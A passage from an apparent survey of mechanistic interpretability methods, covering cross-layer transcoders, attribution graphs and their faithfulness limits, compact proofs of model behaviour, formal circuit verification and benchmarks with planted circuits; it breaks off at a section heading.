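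In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes the shift from SAEs to transcoders as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation, and admits having underrated how big a change it was. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder also models how the output is computed, and can get this wrong even when its outputs are right. Having to match the model's activations at every layer limits how wrong it can be, since, as Olah points out, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. But within a single layer, a transcoder can still use a different mechanism from the model's.

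### Building an attribution graph

The main method comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$z_k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}^{k} h_k), \qquad \hat h^{\text{out}}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{out}}^{k\to\ell} z_k$$

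Here $h_k$ is the residual stream at layer $k$, $z_k$ holds that layer's latents, and $\hat h^{\text{out}}_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. When several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, separate transcoders give a chain of near-duplicate latents, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

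An attribution graph for one prompt takes five steps.

1. Swap every MLP layer for the transcoder's prediction. This gives the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its layer normalisation. Freeze both at these values. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as a constant error term. The result is the local replacement model, which is valid only for this prompt.
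3. Calculate the contributions. With everything else frozen, the input to each latent is a plain sum. Latent $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to latent $t$, where $a_s$ is its activity and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If $a_s$ is 2 and $w_{s\to t}$ is 0.5, the contribution is 1. Tokens, error terms and output logits are also nodes in the graph, but error nodes have no inputs.
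4. Prune. Take the absolute size of every contribution and scale each node's inputs to sum to one, which gives a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.
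5. Group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", and label them.

On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because step 2 guarantees it. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. If the true MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 2, the error term is 3. If it predicts −40, the error term is 45. The match would be exact even if the transcoder had no active latents.

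### How much the graph leaves out

A fairer comparison runs the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention. Run this way, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest text. The test is also strict because errors build up, as each layer's transcoder receives activations altered by earlier errors and never saw such activations in training. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model, where transcoders could replace the late layers with little loss but did worse when they replaced every layer.

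Even much higher agreement doesn't guarantee a useful graph. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied how language models save facts from a conversation, decide what to do with them, and use them later. For Qwen3-0.6B, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. For each stage, they ablated the ten latents that recurred most often in the graphs and compared the change in the output's probability with the change from ablating random latents in the same layers. The difference was 0.259 for deciding what to do with a fact, but only 0.004 for saving one and 0.012 for using one, neither distinguishable from zero. Saving and using facts might depend on other latents or on attention, which their graphs also hold fixed.

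Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token to latent A, then latent B, then the output. A gets 90% of its input from the token, B gets 70% from A, and the output gets 80% from B. Error nodes supply the rest. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the token to the output, which is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. The completeness score is the average of the three percentages, weighted by each node's influence on the output, which is 0.79. For one real prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.37 and 0.78. Both scores measure only how much the latents account for, so a latent that rebuilds the activations by the wrong mechanism still gets full credit.

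Sometimes the errors hide the mechanism being studied. When asked in scrambled spelling to write malware, Haiku refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

Because the graphs freeze attention, they also don't explain why the model attends to a particular token. If an earlier sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and the prompt ends with "Aunt", the graph only traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". The older account of the A B C A B circuit does explain why the model attends there, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a kind of regression from that account. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed a latent that would have prevented it.

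### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contains both routes. In one, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with "capital" latents to promote "Austin". The other leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through the "Texas" latents.

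They tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Setting the "Dallas" latents to a negative multiple of their normal activity weakened the "Texas" latents, left the "say a capital" latents largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" latents and added "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger interventions.

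Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which protects against fitting the explanation to the results. But they selected the published cases because the method had worked on them. They estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas result is good evidence that this model can use Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, but little evidence of how often models reason this way.

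### Which effects could have failed to appear

Some of the predicted effects were almost certain to appear. The graph's direct contributions are calculated using the original model's frozen attention weights, which Ameisen and colleagues also kept frozen during their interventions. If the graph has an edge from A to B, inhibiting A will therefore nearly always weaken B. Predictions about effects further along the graph are more informative, for instance that weakening B also weakens C and changes the answer. In the Dallas case, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the drop in the "Texas" latents.

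Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of this probably comes from direct effects, which are nearly guaranteed. To test whether the local replacement model matches the original in mechanism, they made the same change to both and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they didn't improve the results of this test and in some respects made them slightly worse.

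The interventions in the case studies were also fairly easy tests to pass. They usually changed whole groups of latents, often by more than their normal activity, at whichever layers gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues checked mainly whether other latents and outputs moved in the right direction. It is easy to read too much into such results. When Haiku adds 36 + 59, for example, it seems to work out the last digit separately from the approximate size. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

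Changing single latents would be more precise, but it often has no effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer latents made no difference when ablated one at a time, and attributes this to redundancy. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a measurable effect.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports the largest test of the Dallas type, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, run without freezing its attention. Birardi and Paulo automatically labelled groups of latents based on the latents' activity on several related prompts. They then suppressed the groups for one answer, boosted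 those for another, and counted how often the model switched to the new answer.

| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

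For the capitals, when latents were chosen by their influence in the graph, ignoring the labels, swaps succeeded only 4.2% of the time. The labels carry information that influence alone does not. The counting method raised the success rates, because Birardi and Paulo counted a swap if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a suitable strength if the default factor of 20 failed. The comparison is still fair, because the random latents had the same advantages. But the combinations include the latents for the answer. Boosting "say Sacramento" can produce "Sacramento" without any middle step, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often the model reasons through the state.

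### Readable parts that may match nothing

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaning* makes a general argument against explanations of this kind. An attribution graph describes a stand-in model, which researchers accept because its outputs match the original model's. By that standard, two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every test are equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a similar doubt about circuits pruned from models whose weights are mostly zero.

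The same paper also responds to this problem. In the Dallas experiment, the latents belong to the transcoder, but Haiku produced the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder misdescribed Haiku's computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear in Haiku. The paper concludes that testing predictions on the original model reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the researcher still uses the transcoder's latents to choose what to change.

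This seems right, though a transcoder has to match slightly more than the objection suggests, because it is trained to reproduce the output of every MLP layer and not just the final answer. The reply works best for claims about what a direction can do. Adding the "California" direction makes Haiku name California's capital, so later layers can evidently use that direction to find a capital. The reply is weaker for claims about how the model normally arrives at the direction, because a strong intervention can use a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts, as Makelov and colleagues found with learned directions.

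### A latent the transcoder invented

Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can include a mechanism that the original doesn't have. The original is a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, using the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that contributes

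$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for example, $p \cdot x$ is 3 at the repeated point, so the latent's activity is 1 and its output is $p$, which is correct. One latent has replaced three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The three ordinary latents shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. But the original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, so an attribution graph for this input would show a memorised answer where the layer makes three separate calculations.

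The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorising latent's activity drops to 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Such memorising latents appeared when the data was repetitive enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough, and a lot of one could make up for less of the other. Text collected from the internet also contains many repeated passages, but language models probably memorise some of them, and a memorising latent would then be faithful. The presence of such a latent in a graph doesn't show whether the language model or only the transcoder memorised the passage.

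Olah's proposed remedy is to match Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the layer's Jacobian and the memorising latent's are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{T}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}\rVert_F^2$, which is 6 here because six entries differ by 1. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take far too much compute, but the average of $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{T}}v\rVert^2$ over random vectors $v$ estimates the same quantity up to a constant. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent, but some other latents remained slightly mixed.

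Matching the Jacobian only partly solves the problem. Training can lower the penalty by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active and so have little effect on sparsity but still change the Jacobian. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the model's Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which the transcoder ought to ignore. The penalty also constrains the transcoder only at the points used in training, whereas a proved bound on its error would cover a whole range of inputs. Olah describes the results as preliminary, and they come from a single artificial layer.

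### Steps in the wrong layer

Cross-layer transcoders can hide steps in a model's computation. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a graph in which "Copenhagen" latents activate a "Denmark" latent, and the two groups then keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph reduces the whole chain of "Copenhagen" latents to ones in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and cross-layer transcoders generally shorten the average path from input to output (2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in one comparison). But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model contains the back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark.

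The training penalty encourages this. For a latent with activity $z_i$ it is

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\, z_i)$$

where $w_i$ joins all of the latent's output vectors end to end. Suppose the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful description needs two latents, one that detects A and writes B, and one that detects B and writes C. But a single early latent could detect A and write both B and C. If all activities and output vectors have size 1, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are also 1, the two latents cost $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$, while the single latent costs $\tanh(\sqrt 2) = 0.89$. The cheaper version gives the same outputs on the training data but omits the step from B to C. To expose the mistake, a researcher could ablate B in the original model. C should then disappear, whereas the cross-layer graph implies that it would survive.

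*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this failure in a small model that computes a logical function by known steps. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models. When they do, at least one account is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which, because nobody knows the true steps in those models. Even so, a short path in a cross-layer graph is poor evidence that the model takes few steps.

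### When a model can be said to plan

Claims about planning depend on the order of steps. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed the earlier words of the line as well as the rhyme. In 25 other poems, adding latents for a chosen word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right latents.

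*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. Being able to read the future word from the activations isn't enough, because this would also be possible in a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and plans nothing. Forward planning alone isn't enough either, because after "The capital of Texas" a model might already represent "Austin" but would write "is" next in any case.

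They applied the conditions to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was the right article, and the two smallest always chose "a". The graphs contained "accountant" latents that were active before the article. Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been correct, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random latents did not help. Changing the latents had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because models choose "a" by default.

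Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the "accountant" latent directly raises the score for "an" by changing the same latents while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the latents now did harm about as often as it helped. So the influence runs partly through other latents, such as those for "say *an*", as in the graphs. This supports a graph better than a change in the final answer does, because it also tests how the latents affect that answer.

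The result for couplets was weaker than Haiku's. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the latents for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. The largest model's normal rhyming accuracy was about 60%. To test the second condition, they took the unfinished second lines that the models had written under this influence, and found that the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after these lines than after their original ones. The Qwen-3 models therefore planned the rhyme but showed no strong sign of shaping the line to fit it. In a minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to use latents to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

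## Mathematical proof as a test

The tests described so far rely on samples of prompts, so an explanation might still fail on a case that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using proofs to judge explanations. The researcher turns an explanation into a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and outputs a number, then proves that for every network $M$ of the same design

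$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

One such program runs the network on every possible input and reports its exact accuracy. This requires no explanation of the network, but it takes a lot of computation. Another always outputs zero, which is quick and correct but useless. A good explanation should allow a program to get close to the true accuracy with much less computation than the first program. Researchers therefore judge an explanation by how tight the bound is and how little computation the proof takes.

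A wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the program has to allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts could take. In an ordinary ablation, the researcher instead replaces those parts with average or sampled values.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on networks that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

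According to their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, whichever number comes last in the list. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input 50, 53, 20, 51, the head would give about 90% of its attention to 53, 8% to 51 and 2% to 50, so 53 gets the highest score.

This lets a program skip most of the inputs. The head's output is a weighted average, so, roughly, mixing in two different smaller numbers can't do more harm than mixing in only the worse of them. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the example, it would check 53 and 51 with 50, and separately with 20. It can also assume the least favourable order, which barely weakens the result because the order hardly matters.

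Programs that need less computation avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention rises steadily with a number's size, they can group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the worst one occurs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
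| Group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Group the smaller numbers, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The averaging step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms, which are 9 and −4 for one value of the largest number and 1 and 4 for another. The lead is 5 in both cases, but a program that takes the worst value of each term separately gets 1 − 4 = −3 and can't guarantee anything. If the researcher knows that the second term depends almost entirely on the largest number, the program can add that term's average for each value of the largest number to the first term before looking for the worst case, which gives 5.

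The guarantee concerns only behaviour. The evidence for the mechanism is that the shortcuts work on these weights, which they would not if the weights lacked the structure the explanation describes. A tight bound is therefore not enough to support the explanation unless the proof also takes little compute. The 95.3% proof uses only a small part of the explanation, while the proofs that take less compute need all of it. Gross and colleagues also compared different networks under the same type of proof. The bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores came closer to depending on size alone, although this explained only 41% of the variation for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

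### Errors that rarely add up

Proofs that take less computation give worse bounds because small errors can combine. The network multiplies several matrices to get its attention scores, and the product is described very well by a single direction that represents the size of a number and is about 620 times as strong as the next direction. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, which takes less computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

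Suppose there are 100 errors, each randomly 1 or −1. Their total will usually be between −20 and 20, but in the worst case it is 100. If the right answer leads by 30, the network will almost always be right, but a researcher can't prove it without knowing why the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise and speculate that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case, which would make larger networks easier to handle but would no longer give a guarantee.

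### Two explanations of permutation networks

A dispute about another small task shows what proofs can add to other evidence. The task is to combine two permutations of five objects, which means finding which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as doing one and then the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that do this task, and reached different explanations despite using the same set-up.

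Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation $\rho$ gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. In the simplest case, the matrix is a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. The network would look up the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score each candidate answer $c$ by

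$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the 5 × 5 tables, this counts the objects that $c$ sends to the same place as the right answer does. The right answer scores five and every other candidate at most three. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The evidence looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. One was a four-dimensional version of the tables, and the other recorded only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The researchers could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing the four-dimensional product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

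Stander and colleagues argued that the network instead runs yes-or-no tests, such as whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutations that pass such a test form a coset. Suppose the first permutation moves the object in place 5 to place $i$, and the second moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. The combined permutation passes the test exactly when $i=j$.

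A single neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one for each input:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If $i$ and $j$ are both 2, the sum is zero. If $i$ is 4 and $j$ is 2, the sum is 4, so the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that would pass the test. If $i$ is 2 and $j$ is 4, the sum is −4, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests identify any permutation.

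Stander and colleagues confirmed several predictions of this account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron cover both cases, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. The number of these tests that two permutations both pass equals the number of objects they send to the same place, which is also the trace of the 5 × 5 table. The logits can therefore match the traces even if the network never multiplies matrices. Ablations don't distinguish the explanations either. Neurons that respond to cosets also concentrate on particular representations, so removing those representations damages both proposed circuits.

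### A proof that covers half the networks

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices of the four-dimensional representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors, much as turning a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Each neuron depends on one pair of these vectors. Its response comes from the matrices of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Because the matrices can move a vector to only five places, each input can contribute only five different values, and its contribution is constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

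Both groups were therefore right about individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, each of the 25 pairs of vectors has its own neuron, and the neurons' contributions add up to a score that depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer. The account also explains an older puzzle, which is why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs only five vectors, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

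To turn this into a proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It behaves the same way on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so the program only has to run it once. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program can't prove that the network is right, even if it is.

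| Proof, for 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 did not fit their explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%. So the proofs had failed because of real gaps in the explanation, and the dispute is settled for only about half the networks.

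The coset explanation's score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that their choices may have been too pessimistic. They also point out that a partial explanation can be correct and still give no guarantee. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation didn't fit, the results went in the same direction, so the interventions had not singled out that explanation.

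*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. An intervention tests whether an explanation predicts an effect but doesn't measure how much the explanation simplifies the network. Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs.

### Circuits with guarantees

Others use proofs to check that a circuit matches the full model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that for every input $z$ in a continuous region $Z$

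$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ is the full network's output and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. They join the two into one network with a shared input and give it to a verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs. In a second version, the components outside the circuit may take any values that they could have on inputs in the region. This is a much stricter test than a few sampled ablations.

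The experiments covered only image models, where tiny changes to the input were enough to break the match between the full model and circuits found by sampling. Even a proof guarantees only that the circuit's behaviour matches the model's.

Hadad and colleagues also show why it is hard to prove that a circuit has no unnecessary components. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit has three components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, combined so that equal values cancel. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, so each seems necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the output correct. A circuit three times as large as it needs to be would therefore pass a test that removes one component at a time.

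*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the data set. This protects against results that depend on which examples were sampled, but a search that makes the same mistake every time would also satisfy the guarantee.

### Dictionaries under paraphrase

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) reported bounds for SAEs and transcoders in language models. Ladner and Althoff first measured how much the set of the 20 most active latents can change when someone rewords a sentence. They divided the number of latents in both sets by the number in either set, so two sets of 20 with ten in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages across layers for some of the dictionaries they tested.

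| Dictionary | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

These scores come from a search for the worst case, so they don't describe typical paraphrases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of several paraphrases, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point that changed the latents most. That point may not correspond to any real sentence. The same is true of their opening example, where biology latents disappear from a request about how to "culture a sample" when "someone" may become "somebody".

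They then used a verifier to bound the dictionary's error throughout the box. They call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model if, for every activation $h$ in the box,

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

which means that no entry of the rebuilt vector is off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and the MLP layer's. An attack that finds a large error shows that $\delta$ can't be smaller than that error, while the verifier proves an upper limit. In GPT-2, the limit for the layer 1 SAE was below 1 on average. Both figures rose in later layers, so the worse results there don't come only from a loose proof. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have the harder task.

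Ladner and Althoff next trained the layer 6 SAE to keep its error small throughout each box. This cut the proved limit by about 90% and reduced the average number of active latents from 74 to 14, but the SAE reconstructed the original sentences somewhat less well. The median limit was still about 50, even though the median box extended no more than 0.69 from its centre in any direction. When they used fixed box sizes instead, the training lowered the limit for larger boxes but nearly tripled it for the smallest.

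Even after this training, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 latents would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The dictionary may still describe the model correctly, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If a rewording changes what the model computes, a faithful dictionary should show different latents. These results are therefore about robustness. A small $\delta$ guarantees close reconstruction, which is still weak evidence about any single latent.

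### Obstacles in large models

Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately, using boxes built from sampled activations. To cover a whole model, they would have to prove that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box for the next. Their boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, and each attention and MLP layer loosens them further. Gross and colleagues met the same problem of compounding errors in a network with a single attention head.

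Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative compact proofs for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes building the proof from a sparse crosscoder, a learned dictionary whose latents are shared across layers. A proof could then follow the same latents through the network, whereas ordinary SAEs describe each layer separately.

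A proof also requires an exact statement of what the model should do. This is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a truthful or harmless reply. Researchers could still prove narrower claims about a language model, such as which of two names it gives a higher probability on a fixed set of sentence templates.

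## Control experiments with known answers, random networks and nonsense tasks

Researchers can't yet prove that explanations of large language models are correct, so they rely mostly on scores for circuits and dictionaries. To check whether a score is informative, they can compute it in cases where they already know the right explanation and see whether a method finds it. They can also compute it where there is nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights. Medical researchers check a new test for a disease in the same way, on people known to have it and people known not to, because a test that is positive for 90% of patients is useless if it is also positive for 90% of healthy people.

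### Planted circuits

The most direct way to know the correct explanation of a network is to build the network from a program. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a Tracr network, and the two compiled circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests also came from Tracr.

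A method that works on a compiled network may fail on one that learned its task from data, because compiled networks have an unusually simple structure. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition, and compilation does not create backup heads.

InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) uses networks trained by gradient descent to contain a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers perform interchange interventions and adjust the weights until each intervention has the effect it would have in the chosen algorithm. They also train the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. However, the circuits may be too easy to find, because the training optimizes for exactly the effects that intervention methods measure and removes the faint contributions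 from other components that make real circuits hard to separate from the rest of the network.

Comparing an explanation with a known answer is still valuable because it exposes mistakes that would be missed by checking only whether the outputs match. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which the explanation leaves out steps of the computation.

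### MIB and circuits

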